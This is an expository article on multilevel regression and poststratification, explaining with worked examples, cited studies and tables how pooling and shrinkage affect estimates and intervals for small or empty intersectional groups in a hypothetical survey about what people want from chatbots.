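
Adding effects in percentage points can give an estimate below 0 or above 100 per cent. Suppose half of a reference group wants the chatbot's opinion, and each of two attributes alone raises the share to 80 per cent. Adding 30 points for each attribute gives an impossible 110 per cent for people with both. On the logit scale, each attribute multiplies the odds by four, so people with both have odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

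The same logit effect therefore changes a percentage by a different number of points depending on the starting percentage. An effect of 1 on the logit scale raises 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but it raises 90 per cent only to 96. For the same reason, an interaction can be zero on one scale but not on the other. In the example, people with both attributes show no interaction on the logit scale, yet their percentage is 16 points below what adding the percentage-point effects would give. A researcher who reports no interaction for an intersectional group needs to specify the scale.

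#### The variances and how the model learns them

The model has 11 sets of terms after μ: four for single attributes, six for pairs and one for full cells. The numbers in each set come from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ that measures how much the terms in that set usually vary:

| Set of terms | Number of terms | What a large σ would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 10 | Countries give quite different answers, other things being equal |
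| Religion | 6 | Religions do |
| Gender | 3 | Genders do |
| Sexuality | 4 | Sexualities do |
| The six kinds of pair | 184 in total | The effect of one attribute depends heavily on another |
| Full cell | 720 | Exact combinations often differ from what everything else predicts |

An ordinary regression could not reliably estimate 927 terms from only 1,500 respondents. The multilevel model is workable because each σ limits how far the terms in its set can move from zero without good evidence. If religions barely differ in the data, the σ for religion will be small, and the model will pull all six religion terms strongly towards zero.

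The model estimates σ by comparing how much groups differ with how much they would differ by chance. For a simplified example in percentage points, suppose there are 100 cells with 40 respondents each, and about 40 per cent of people say yes. One person's answer has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so chance alone gives the cell averages a variance of 0.24/40 = 0.006. If the variance of the averages around their predictions is actually 0.0124, 0.0064 is left over. The square root of 0.0064 is 0.08, so the cells typically deviate from their predictions by 8 percentage points.

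This works well with 100 well-filled cells but badly when there are only three groups, such as three genders. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) follows the common practice of giving each σ a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen before looking at the data. Its prior allows values from zero to about 2 on the logit scale. With only a few categories, the data add little to the prior. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2023) expect hardly any pooling of effects for attributes with fewer than three categories, such as sex in their American data.

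Priors also distinguish between sets of effects that fit the data equally well. Stan's *Multilevel regression and poststratification*, a guide for users of a popular program for fitting these models, gives the example of a model with effects for state and age. Adding a constant to every state effect and subtracting it from every age effect would leave the predictions unchanged. Only the priors, which pull each set of effects towards zero, make one version more probable than the other.

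The σ for full cells matters most for intersectional groups and is also the hardest to estimate. Suppose the 1,500 respondents were spread evenly, with about two in each of the 720 cells. If the true variance between cells were 0.0064, a typical deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the estimated variance would be roughly 0.009. The data would then be consistent with a typical deviation anywhere from zero to about 15 points. Real samples are less even, so most of the evidence would come from a few well-filled cells.

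Using those cells to judge the rest requires exchangeability, the assumption that before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect any particular cell's interaction to be larger than or different from another's. The model would thus use what it learned about straight Christian women in the United States to estimate how far gay, non-binary Muslims in the UK might differ from the prediction for their group.

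Many researchers leave the cell terms out. The model in Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* includes interactions between every pair of demographic attributes, and Cerina and Duch's model has no interactions between them. Leaving the cell terms out is reasonable for estimating opinion in a whole state, but for an intersectional group it assumes in advance how the attributes combine. Without interaction terms, the estimate for non-binary Muslims will always be the sum of the separate effects, even if a thousand of them take part and all disagree with it.

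### A worked example

Take one cell and suppose its additive prediction is 40 per cent. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the pairs, so that the cell's own term covers the whole interaction. Cells typically deviate from their additive predictions by 8 points, a variance of 0.0064, and one person's answer has a variance of 0.24. The weight on the cell's own data is

0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.24/n)

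This is the Battese-Harter-Fuller weight with those numbers put in. Now suppose four people from the cell respond and three say yes. Their direct estimate is 75 per cent, which is 35 points above the prediction. The pooling weight is 0.0064/0.0664, or about 0.10, so the estimate moves about a tenth of the way:

40 + 0.096 × 35 = 43.4 per cent

The table shows what happens with more respondents, if 75 per cent of them always say yes:

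| Respondents in the cell | Weight on their answers | Estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 24–56% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 43% | 28–58% |
| 40 | 0.52 | 58% | 47–69% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 72% | 67–77% |

The cell's own respondents outweigh the prediction only once there are 38 of them. With four respondents, the range is only about two points narrower than with none. Their answers alone would have a margin of error of almost 50 points either way, so nearly all of the apparent precision comes from the assumption that cells seldom differ much from their predictions.

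The estimate therefore depends heavily on the typical deviation of 8 points. With the same four respondents and a typical deviation of 4 points, the estimate would be 41 per cent, with a range of 33 to 49. With 16 points, it would be 50 per cent, with a range of 24 to 77. The first result suggests that most of the group doesn't want the chatbot's opinion, while under the second, those who want it could be a majority or a minority. A survey of 1,500 people may not be enough to distinguish between these values of σ.

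This calculation is a linear approximation that works in percentage points and treats σ and the additive prediction as known. Working in percentage points makes little difference here, since the same calculation on the logit scale gives about 43.5 per cent. It would matter more for rare answers, because a spread on the logit scale that corresponds to 8 points when 40 per cent say yes corresponds to only 3 points when 10 per cent do.

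The second simplification makes the ranges too narrow. Rao and Rao describe corrections that add the errors from estimating the regression and the variance. These errors shrink as the number of areas grows. A Bayesian model instead averages over the values of σ that fit the data and the prior.

### What the model does for an empty cell

When n = 0, the pooling weight is zero, so the estimate is whatever the rest of the model predicts. Small-area statisticians have long made estimates like this. Rao and Rao describe a method that the World Bank has used around the world to map poverty, which can estimate poverty in a district that has no respondents. They call it essentially a synthetic estimator, because the district's own effect disappears when the method averages over its simulations. A later version keeps the estimated effect for districts with respondents and uses the older method for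 the others.

The accuracy of the prediction depends on which other groups are missing from the data. The family-quarrel survey has 1,500 respondents, an average of 25 for each pair of country and religion and 83 for each pair of religion and gender. If non-binary Muslims in several countries were keener on the chatbot's opinion than the separate effects suggest, the religion×gender term would capture the difference. The model would then apply that difference to non-binary Muslims in the UK, even if none had answered the survey.

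Small minorities often have few respondents even when only two attributes are combined. If the attributes were independent, PRISM would be expected to have about six UK-born people among its 31 Muslims, four among its 21 non-binary people, and no non-binary Muslims from any country. The religion×gender term for non-binary Muslims would then have no data and stay at zero. The estimate for non-binary Muslims born in the UK would come almost entirely from the separate averages for Muslims, non-binary people and people born in the UK, with small adjustments based on the six UK-born Muslims and four UK-born non-binary people.

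Those averages are uncertain. On a question where about 40 per cent say yes, an average over 31 people has a standard error of about 9 points, and an average over 21 people has one of about 11. Without pooling, these errors would roughly double the margin for the empty cell, from 16 points either way to 32. Pooling the religion and gender effects would reduce the margin, but the estimate would then rely on how much other religions and genders differ from one another.

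The model has even less information when a whole category is empty. If nobody in the survey is non-binary, the model can only draw a gender effect for them from the bell curve for gender, whose σ it learned from men and women. The resulting estimate would be close to the average for men and women, with a very wide range, and would contain no information about non-binary people.

### What poststratification adds

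The regression gives a predicted share p for every cell. The second step in MRP combines these predictions into an estimate for a larger group S, using the number of people N in each cell:

share in S = Σ N(cell) × p(cell) / Σ N(cell)

Both sums run over the cells in S. The counts come from a population table, usually based on a census or a large official survey. Cerina and Duch built one for the United States with 117,844 cells, which combine state, sex, ethnicity, age, education, income and how people voted in 2016. One cell contains 198.43 Black men in Alabama aged 55 to 64 who have no degree, have a household income of $50,000 to $75,000 and voted Republican in 2016. A cell for Asian women over 65 in Wyoming contains 0.06 people. The counts include fractions because Cerina and Duch had to estimate how people voted, which the official data don't record.

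If S is a single cell, the formula becomes N × p / N, so the count cancels and leaves p, the regression's prediction. For example, gay, non-binary Muslims born in the UK are a single cell in a model with only those four attributes, so poststratification doesn't change their estimate. The estimate is the same whether the population has 500 such people or 50,000, so the accuracy of the count doesn't affect it. Any claim that poststratification has made this estimate representative is therefore mistaken.

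Poststratification starts to matter when the group contains several cells. Say the model also includes age. The group of non-binary Muslims born in the UK now has a cell for each age group, and the model might predict that 45 per cent of those under 35 want the chatbot's opinion but only 25 per cent of the rest. If 70 per cent of the group is under 35, the estimate is

0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 25 = 39 per cent

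Online surveys tend to attract younger people. If nine in ten of the respondents were under 35, averaging the predictions over the respondents would give 43 per cent instead. Poststratification removes this four-point error, but it requires the age distribution of non-binary Muslims born in the UK.

Adding attributes in this way can't correct for differences within a cell. The method still assumes that the people in each cell who responded and those who didn't would give similar answers. Cerina and Duch call this the ignorability assumption and stress that the validity of the estimates depends on it.

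Combining cells also cancels errors, which is a large part of MRP's appeal for estimating state opinion. If a state consisted of 100 cells of equal size, and their predictions had independent errors of 8 points, the error in the state's average would be 0.8 points. The estimate for any single cell would still have an error of 8 points, so predicting a state's vote accurately is weak evidence that the estimates for its cells are right.

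### Extensions for sparse combinations

Adding more interactions is the most direct way to improve estimates for small groups. In *Deep Interactions with MRP* (2013), Ghitza and Gelman applied MRP to turnout and voting in small electoral subgroups. Gao and colleagues explain that Ghitza and Gelman's extension lets both the levels and the slopes in the regression vary with interactions. A slope describes how answers change as some quantity increases. For instance, the effect of age in years could differ between religions, which takes one extra number per religion. A separate interaction for every combination of religion and age group takes many more.

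When a model has many interactions, most will be close to zero, and the difficulty is finding the few that aren't. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) uses priors that help select which higher-order interactions to keep. Its survey had 2,002 respondents, and most of the cells were empty or sparse. In a related approach described by Rao and Rao, each area has its own multiplier λᵢ, so that the area effects have variance λᵢ²σᵥ². Most areas' estimates stay close to the prediction, but an estimate can move away from it when there is strong evidence that the area is different. That evidence has to come from the area's own respondents, so this could improve the estimate for an unusual cell with 40 respondents but not for an empty one.

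#### Borrowing from the right neighbours

The basic model pulls the estimate for a sparse category towards the average of all the others. This makes little sense for age. If a survey has hardly anyone over 75, people in their late sixties are probably a better guide to them than the average adult.

Gao and colleagues build this into the priors. In their autoregressive version, the effect for each age group comes from a bell curve centred on ρ times the effect for the group just below it:

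effect(j) ~ Normal(ρ × effect(j − 1), σ²)

If ρ is 0, the model shares no information between neighbouring age groups and is the same as the basic model. If ρ is fixed at 1, the model is a random walk, in which each age group's effect is centred on its neighbour's. Gao and colleagues tested the three versions on simulated surveys with 12 age groups and too few or too many people over 60. Support rose steadily with age in some simulations, and peaked or dipped in middle age in others. The random walk gave the least biased estimates for subgroups.

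Cerina and Duch use random walks for age and income, and a similar prior that lets the estimate for each state draw on data from neighbouring states. Religion, gender and sexuality are harder to model this way because their categories have no natural order or geographic arrangement. A researcher could decide that estimates for non-binary people should draw more on data from women than from men, or estimates for Muslims more on data from Christians than from atheists, but this would be a substantive claim about those groups, and the data that could test it are missing.

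Another approach is to predict the effects from outside information. Gao and colleagues' model centres each state's effect on a value predicted from its region, past vote and share of religious conservatives. The model then pulls a state with few respondents towards similar states instead of the national average. The same approach could help with the 23 countries that have a single participant in PRISM. Cerina and Duch warn that results can be very sensitive to the choice of predictors, and that without good ones the model may pool too much. For a cell such as non-binary Muslims born in the UK, a good predictor would have to be already measured for that group, such as its answers to a related question in a much larger survey, and few such predictors exist.

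Fitting methods also differ in which groups most influence the regression. Standard methods give the most influence to areas with precise data, although those areas' estimates depend on the regression least. Observed best prediction, which Rao and Rao describe, gives more influence to areas with noisier data because their estimates rely more on the regression. In the original tests, it did much better than the standard approach when the regression had the wrong form, and about as well when the form was right and there were many areas.

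#### Replacing the regression with trees

Some researchers replace the regression, often with methods based on decision trees. A tree divides respondents with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is Muslim and then whether they are under 35. Its prediction for a person is the average answer of the respondents in the same branch. Researchers don't have to list the interactions in advance, because the tree can include them through its splits. For example, a tree that splits by gender only among Muslims includes an interaction between gender and religion.

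A single tree can easily fit noise, so these methods combine many. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up the predictions of many trees and use priors to keep each tree small. Random forests average trees grown on different random samples of the data. Rao and Rao describe a version that combines a random forest with a separate effect for each area, so that data from an area's own respondents can still correct the forest's prediction. They caution that some of these methods need many areas.

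Trees also pool data across groups, though less visibly. Two non-binary Muslims are too few to justify a branch of their own, so the tree puts them in a larger group, perhaps all Muslims under 35. That larger group can change from tree to tree, so it would be hard to explain to members of a small group whose answers were used to estimate theirs. Gao and colleagues make a similar objection, that it isn't clear how BART borrows information between related categories, whereas anyone can read the ρ in a structured prior.

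The gain in accuracy may not be worth that loss. Several papers reported that machine learning clearly outperformed traditional MRP, but Goplerud (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, argues that many of these comparisons were unfair because the traditional models left out interactions and nonlinear effects that could be important. When he added interactions, the multilevel models nearly matched the best machine-learning methods or beat them.

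## When borrowing from similar groups makes an estimate worse

A multilevel model pulls the estimate for a small cell towards a prediction based mostly on answers from people outside that cell. Statisticians have proved that this kind of pooling reduces the total error across many groups, but it can still make the estimates for some groups worse.

### A guarantee about the total

Suppose researchers have an average for each of several groups, all with the same sampling variance. The obvious estimate for each group is its own average. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that with three or more groups, a different method always gives a lower expected total squared error. His proof assumes that sampling errors are normally distributed, but it holds whatever the true averages are, even if the groups are unrelated.

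James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, published a simple formula in 1961. Let yᵢ be a group's own average, mᵢ a guess made beforehand, ψ the sampling variance and k the number of groups. The estimate is

mᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)ψ / S) × (yᵢ − mᵢ)

where S is the sum of the squared gaps between the averages and the guesses. If the guesses are poor, S is large and the formula leaves the averages almost unchanged. If they are exactly right, the expected total squared error is 2ψ instead of kψ, so with 100 groups pooling removes 98 per cent of it.

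*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) treats 18 baseball players as the groups and uses each player's first 45 attempts to predict how often he would get a hit during the rest of the 1970 season. Pulling every player towards the average of all 18 cut the total squared error by 71 per cent and gave a better prediction for 15 of them. One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He had succeeded in 40 per cent of his early attempts, and the formula lowered his prediction to 29 per cent, but he achieved 34.6 per cent over the rest of the season.

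Pooling did little harm to Clemente's estimate, because his early record was off by almost as much in the other direction. A simulation in the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows a clearer loss. Nine of its ten groups have true values within two standard errors of the guess, and the tenth is four standard errors away. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, pooling reduced the average squared error for each of the nine and lowered the total across all ten from 10.1 to 8.1, but it raised the outlying group's error from 1.08 to 2.04.

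Stein pointed this out in his original paper. Other groups' data can't help estimate one unrelated average, so an overall gain must come with a loss for some groups. In his extreme case, every group but one matches its prediction. With k groups, pooling then halves the total squared error but multiplies the exceptional group's squared error by k/4, or 180 for 720 groups. Stein thought this might be intolerable for some purposes. An increase that large couldn't happen to a group with four respondents, because the group would have to be about 27 standard errors from its prediction, and one standard error is 24 percentage points.

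The theorem doesn't strictly apply to MRP, because cells have very different numbers of respondents. Methods that keep the guarantee when sample sizes differ may pull the noisiest averages least, a problem Morris (2012) calls the reversed shrinkage defect. MRP pulls the noisiest averages most, which is sensible if the cells' deviations from their predictions follow the bell curve in the model. But the guarantee of lower error then depends on the model being right.

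### How unusual a cell has to be

Take the earlier cell with an additive prediction of 40 per cent, a typical deviation of 8 points and four respondents. Its pooling weight γ is about 0.10, and the sampling variance ψ of its direct estimate is 0.24/4 = 0.06. If the cell's true share is a distance d from the prediction, the expected squared errors are:

pooled estimate: (1 − γ)²d² + γ²ψ

direct estimate: ψ

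The pooled estimate is biased because it covers only a fraction γ of the distance from the prediction to the truth, and it still contains some sampling noise. Averaged over cells whose true values typically differ from the prediction by 8 points, its root mean squared error is about 8 points, compared with 24 for the direct estimate.

If 70 per cent of this cell's members would say yes, the pooled estimate would average 43 per cent, with an error of about 27 points. The direct estimate would do slightly better, with an error of about 23 or 24 points.

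Setting the two squared errors equal and solving for d gives the break-even deviation:

d = √(ψ + 2σ²) = √(0.06 + 2 × 0.0064) = 0.27

Here σ is the typical deviation, 0.08, or 8 points. Pooling therefore makes the estimate worse if the cell is more than about 27 points from its prediction. If deviations follow a bell curve with that spread, only about one cell in 1,300 is that unusual, so pooling is a very good choice for a cell chosen at random. But researchers often choose to study a group such as non-binary Muslims because they suspect that its members want something different.

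More respondents reduce the error but also lower the break-even point. The following table keeps the true share at 70 per cent and the variance of one answer at 0.24:

| Respondents | Error of pooled estimate | Error of direct estimate | Break-even deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| 10 | 24 points | 15 points | 19 points |
| 40 | 15 points | 8 points | 14 points |
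| 400 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points | 12 points |

With four respondents, the direct and pooled estimates are both poor, and pooling makes little difference. With 40, the direct estimate is fairly informative, and pooling nearly doubles the error. Pooling can therefore hurt an unusual group most when it has enough respondents to show that it is unusual but too few to outweigh the prediction from similar groups.

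### What the data cannot show about an empty cell

An empty cell, one with no survey respondents, has no direct estimate and therefore no break-even point. An interaction of zero and an interaction of 30 points would produce the same survey data, so the data do not identify the interaction.

The model still gives the empty cell its earlier estimate of 40 per cent, with a range of 24 to 56. Data from a million more respondents in other cells would make the prediction of 40 and the spread of 8 more certain, but wouldn't measure this cell's interaction, so the range would still extend 16 points either way.

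The width of the range is therefore an assumption about how much this cell could differ from the prediction, based on how much others do. As the previous section showed, a survey of 1,500 people might not even settle how much others do. Different values give quite different answers:

| Assumed typical deviation | Range for the empty cell | Average estimate with four respondents, if the truth is 70% | Error of that estimate |
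|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 32–48% | 41% | 29 points |
| 8 points | 24–56% | 43% | 27 points |
| 16 points | 9–71% | 49% | 22 points |

The estimate for the empty cell is 40 per cent in every row. Only the last row's range includes the true share, and at 9 to 71 per cent it is too wide to show much about what the group wants. A researcher who reported the first row would appear to have found that most of the group says no, but that result would come from the choice of 4 points.

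### Groups whose identities conflict

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes pooling as learning from the experience of others, which always raises the question "Which others?" MRP usually treats cells as exchangeable, so it borrows from all the other cells in the same way. Exchangeable cells can have very different interactions, as long as nothing known beforehand suggests which ones are unusual.

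For some questions, we know beforehand that members of a group may face a conflict that similar groups don't. Suppose the question is whether a chatbot that gives relationship advice should mention what the user's religion teaches about same-sex couples. Straight Muslims can answer without applying the teaching to their own relationships, and gay atheists can answer without accepting its authority. Some gay Muslims have to reconcile the teaching with their own relationships. They might want the chatbot to leave religion out, offer an interpretation that accepts them, or state the traditional teaching plainly. Straight Muslims and gay atheists don't face that conflict, so their answers are poor evidence of how people resolve it.

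This is a reason to expect a larger interaction, even if a researcher can't guess its direction, but it isn't proof. People who feel pulled both ways may give answers in between, which is roughly what an additive model predicts. The same people may feel no conflict over how long a chatbot's answers should be, so exchangeability can be reasonable for one question and doubtful for another.

An invented example shows how easily a model could miss the problem. Suppose 700 of the 720 cells typically deviate from their predictions by 6 points, and 20 cells with conflicting identities deviate by 30. Across all 720, the typical deviation is

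√((700 × 6² + 20 × 30²) / 720) = 7.7 points

A model with a single spread would give every empty cell a range of about 15 points either way. That range would contain the true value for 99 per cent of the ordinary cells but only 39 per cent of the 20 conflicted ones. The overall rate would be 97 per cent, so someone who checked only that figure would conclude that the ranges were slightly too wide.

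### Intervals that are right only on average

Intervals can fail unusual groups even when the model has the right bell curve. A Bayesian 95 per cent interval is right for 95 per cent of cells if their true values are distributed as the model assumes. For a particular cell, the chance depends on how far it is from its prediction. Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, give the chance as

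Φ(a + b) − Φ(a − b), where a = d√ψ / σ² and b = 1.96 × √(1 + ψ/σ²)

and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the cell with four respondents and a typical deviation of 8 points, this works out as follows:

| True share | Chance that the 95% range contains it |
|---|---|
| 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 48% | 99.9% |
| 56% | 58% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 70% | Practically zero |

The last row is easy to check without the formula. Even if all four respondents say yes, the pooled estimate is 46 per cent and its range ends at 61, so no set of answers from them would produce a range that includes 70 per cent.

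Burris and Hoff show that coverage varies more when the spread between groups is small compared with the sampling variance, as it usually is for tiny groups. Studying more groups doesn't solve this. According to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012), the coverage error of some common approximate intervals shrinks in proportion to one over the number of areas, but that is coverage averaged over the possible true values. Burris and Hoff point out that coverage for a particular area would still depend on its true value even if the model described the areas perfectly.

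Pooling can therefore give good results on average and still give bad results for unusual groups. *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator* (Morris, 1977) gives an example in which pooled intervals were 37 per cent shorter than the usual ones and contained the true values more often than claimed. That may be all that matters to someone summarizing many groups, but it offers little reassurance to someone who needs an estimate for one particular group.

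When a cell has no respondents and the prediction and spread are fixed, its range is the same every time, so the range either always contains the cell's true share or never does. Only a range from 0 to 100 per cent is guaranteed to contain the true share for every possible group.

### Protecting unusual groups

#### Limiting how far an estimate moves

Efron and Morris proposed a compromise, called limited translation, that lets pooling move an estimate only a set distance from the group's own average. In the baseball data, they set the limit at about 0.68 standard errors. This raised the prediction for Clemente from 29.0 to 35.1 per cent, close to the 34.6 per cent he achieved. In theory, the limit reduces the largest possible expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of his direct estimate, while keeping 80 per cent of the overall gain from pooling.

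The limit made the estimate for Thurman Munson worse. He had succeeded in only 17.8 per cent of his early attempts but managed 31.6 per cent afterwards. Full pooling predicted 24.4 per cent, and the limited version only 21.8. The limit depends only on how unusual the early results look, so it applies both to players who really are unusual, like Clemente, and to players whose early results were misleading, like Munson. In the same way, it would limit pooling for any group whose respondents look unusual, including ordinary groups with unlucky samples.

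#### Restoring the spread between groups

Pooled estimates are also too similar to one another. If every cell had four respondents and true values typically differed from their predictions by 8 points, the pooled estimates would typically differ from those predictions by only 2.5 points. A researcher who used them to count the groups that differ sharply from their predictions would count far too few. In 1984, the statistician Thomas Louis proposed constraining the estimates to vary as much as the true values are thought to. With cells of equal size, this means replacing the pooling weight γ with its square root, which here raises the weight from 0.10 to 0.31.

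The next table compares the methods for the cell with four respondents. The limited version can move at most one standard error, or 24 points, from the direct estimate. The errors are root mean squared errors, based on the exact chances of each result among four people:

| Method | Estimate if three of four say yes | Error if the truth is 40% | Error if the truth is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 75% | 24 points | 23 points |
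| Full pooling | 43% | 2 points | 27 points |
| Limited translation | 51% | 9 points | 22 points |
| Constrained estimate | 51% | 8 points | 22 points |

Both compromises reduce the error for the unusual cell by about 5 points and raise it by 6 or 7 for a cell that matches its prediction. That is a serious drawback because most cells are close to their predictions. Constrained estimates are still useful for describing how much groups differ overall, but they aren't much better at identifying the unusual groups. Neither method changes the estimate for an empty cell, which has no direct estimate to stay near and no deviation to enlarge.

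#### Intervals with the same coverage for every group

Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, borrow information from other groups without giving up coverage for any of them. An ordinary 95 per cent interval allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error on each side. Yu and Hoff keep the total at 5 per cent but divide it unequally, using a prediction based on the other groups. For a possible true value above the prediction, they assign nearly all of the 5 per cent to cases where the group's own average is too low. Their method therefore rules out such a value more readily when the group's average lies below it, towards the prediction. Burris and Hoff extend the method to models with predictors and neighbouring areas. They predict each group's value from the other groups' data alone, and the coverage holds even if that prediction is badly wrong.

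The cost is width. For a group whose average falls exactly on the prediction, Yu and Hoff give an example in which the interval is 84 per cent as wide as the ordinary one. The interval can be much wider than usual for a group far from the prediction. Applying their formula to the cell with four respondents gives:

| Respondents who say yes | Bayesian range | Ordinary direct interval | Constant-coverage interval |
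|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four | 28–58% | 27–100% | 35–100% |
| Four of four | 31–61% | 52–100% | 41–100% |

Borrowing narrows the direct interval by 8 points in the first row but widens it by 11 in the second, where the respondents look most unusual. These figures come from modelling the sampling error as a normal distribution with a known variance, which is crude for four people. An exact interval for three out of four runs from 19 to 99 per cent.

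#### Explaining the deviation

The remaining option is to make the prediction more accurate for unusual groups. Gao and colleagues did this for American states by using predictors such as region and past vote.

In a survey about chatbots, a predictor could mark the cells whose members are likely to face a conflict on the question. Suppose respondents in other marked cells are 25 points more likely to say yes than the separate effects suggest. The prediction for the cell then rises from 40 to 65 per cent. If its true share is 70 per cent, the pooled estimate now averages about 65, and its error drops from 27 points to 5. Unlike the other remedies, adding a predictor can also improve the estimate for a cell with no respondents.

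But those 25 points have to be estimated from respondents in the marked cells. If those cells had only 25 respondents in total, the standard error of the effect would be about 10 points, and if they had none, the effect could not be estimated. Marking a cell wrongly would also distort its estimate. A cell whose true share is 40 per cent would get an estimate of about 63 per cent.

A more cautious version gives the marked cells their own, wider spread without assuming a direction. Stein similarly recommended dividing the groups into blocks and pooling within each block if the blocks differed appreciably, but he wanted each block to contain many groups. Only a few cells may have a particular conflict, and most of those may be empty.

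## Tests of these estimates against known answers

Pooling works well when groups differ from their predictions about as much as the model assumes. To check whether real groups do, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They usually take a very large survey, treat its averages as the truth, and see how well a model can recover them from a small sample of its respondents. They also compare estimates with election results. Most of these tests concern opinion in places, such as American states, because researchers seldom know the true answers for a group like non-binary Muslims.

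### Opinion in American states

In *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, Lax and Phillips (2009) made the first systematic comparison of MRP with direct estimates, using more than 100 surveys on gay rights and polls from the 1988 presidential election. With very large samples, the two methods were about equally accurate. As the samples shrank, direct estimates became much worse while MRP estimates barely changed. Lax and Phillips concluded that about 1,400 respondents nationwide could be enough to estimate opinion in every state, and suggested using the method for other subsets of the population.

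But their small-sample tests covered only two subjects, same-sex marriage and voting for president. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, ran a test with 89 policy questions. At least 25,000 people had answered each question, and Buttice and Highton treated their average answer in each state as that state's true opinion. For each question, they drew 200 random samples of 1,500 people and estimated opinion in every state from each sample. In a typical sample, about half of the states have fewer than 20 respondents and the smallest has about three, so the states in this test often had as few respondents as the smaller religious and gender groups in PRISM.

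The average correlation between the estimates and the truth, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, varied by question from 0.09 to 0.91, with a median of 0.56. It averaged 0.81 on 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research and 0.51 on the others, so Lax and Phillips had tested MRP on one of the subjects where it works best.

The errors were also large, averaging more than three-quarters of the standard deviation between states on nearly half of the questions. If state opinions follow a bell curve, giving every state the true national average would produce an average error of about 0.8 standard deviations. On many questions, then, MRP was little better than assuming that all states have the same opinion. Direct estimates tended to be even worse, so Buttice and Highton don't recommend going back to them, but they argue that a method can be more accurate than the alternative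 and still too inaccurate to use.

Lax and Phillips welcomed the study in a reply that Gelman (2013) published in *mister p whats its secret sauce*. They agreed that researchers should use MRP cautiously and recommended including a predictor substantively related to the question. They also said that adding deeper interactions does nothing for small samples, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find the interaction for a tiny group. In a response that Gelman (2013) posted a few days later, Buttice and Highton repeated their main worry, that researchers with a single national sample and no access to the true values can't easily tell whether their estimates are good.

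### What predicted success

Buttice and Highton looked for the causes of this variation. How well age, education, gender and race predicted individual answers made little difference. Two other things mattered a great deal:

- how well the state-level predictors, the Republican share of the presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives, explained differences between states
- how much of the total variation in opinion was between states rather than within them.

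Together with the demographic predictors, these explained 92 per cent of the variation in average correlation across the 89 questions.

The two tended to go together, so Buttice and Highton separated them in a simulation. They created populations of 100,000 people with opinion evenly divided overall, then varied how much the states differed and how well a state-level predictor tracked the differences. Each setting had 500 samples of 1,500 people. Buttice and Highton reported errors in standard deviations. The table converts them to approximate percentage points, using the share of variation between states that they chose for each setting:

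| State-level predictor | Differences between states | Correlation with truth | Average error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Small | 0.17 | 2 points | 85% |
| Weak | Large | 0.61 | 6 points | 80% |
| Strong | Small | 0.66 | 1.5 points | 91% |
| Strong | Large | 0.87 | 4 points | 79% |

A high correlation doesn't mean a small error. The estimates in the last row rank the states very well, but they miss by about twice as many points as those in the first row, where the states hardly differ. Correlation suits political scientists who want to know whether states with more support for a policy are more likely to adopt it, but a developer who wants to know what one group prefers needs the error in points.

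The simulation also confirms that an average can hide poor coverage. In the last row, only 28 per cent of the states had intervals that contained the truth between 85 and 95 per cent of the time. Coverage was too low in 42 per cent of them and too high in the other 30. (These intervals came from repeatedly resampling the respondents, so they don't directly test the Bayesian ranges discussed earlier.)

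Doubling the samples from 1,500 to 3,000 people hardly improved the estimates. With 10,000 people, the average correlation on the real questions rose from 0.58 to 0.75, and the average error fell from 0.71 to 0.49 standard deviations.

#### Predictors for smaller places

In *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?* (a 2010 working paper, published as an article in 2012), Warshaw and Rodden tested MRP in congressional and state senate districts. They merged three surveys to get 70,000 to 110,000 answers on each of six issues. For each test, they set aside about three-quarters of the answers as the truth and drew much smaller samples from the rest, repeating the process 500 times.

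MRP estimates of opinion on same-sex marriage in 436 congressional districts, based on a national sample of 2,500 people, had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the true values. They were closer to the true values than the direct estimates in 81 per cent of the individual comparisons. MRP's advantage was greatest in districts with fewer than ten respondents, where it roughly halved the error, and disappeared in districts with more than 120.

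The benchmark in this test was itself a survey estimate, based on the answers that Warshaw and Rodden set aside. These averaged about 195 per congressional district, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. The 1,942 state senate districts averaged only about 44 each, for a margin of about 15 points. Some of the apparent error in the MRP estimates therefore came from the benchmark.

Referendums gave them a better benchmark. Warshaw and Rodden compared estimates based on about 17,000 survey respondents with votes on banning same-sex marriage in five states:

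| Districts | Average error of direct estimates | Average error of MRP |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional | 6.8 points | 5.6 points |
| State senate | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

Some of these errors may reflect differences between the survey question and the ballot measure, or between people who answer surveys and people who vote. Still, an error of 6 points with 17,000 respondents is a useful reference for judging estimates made from 1,500.

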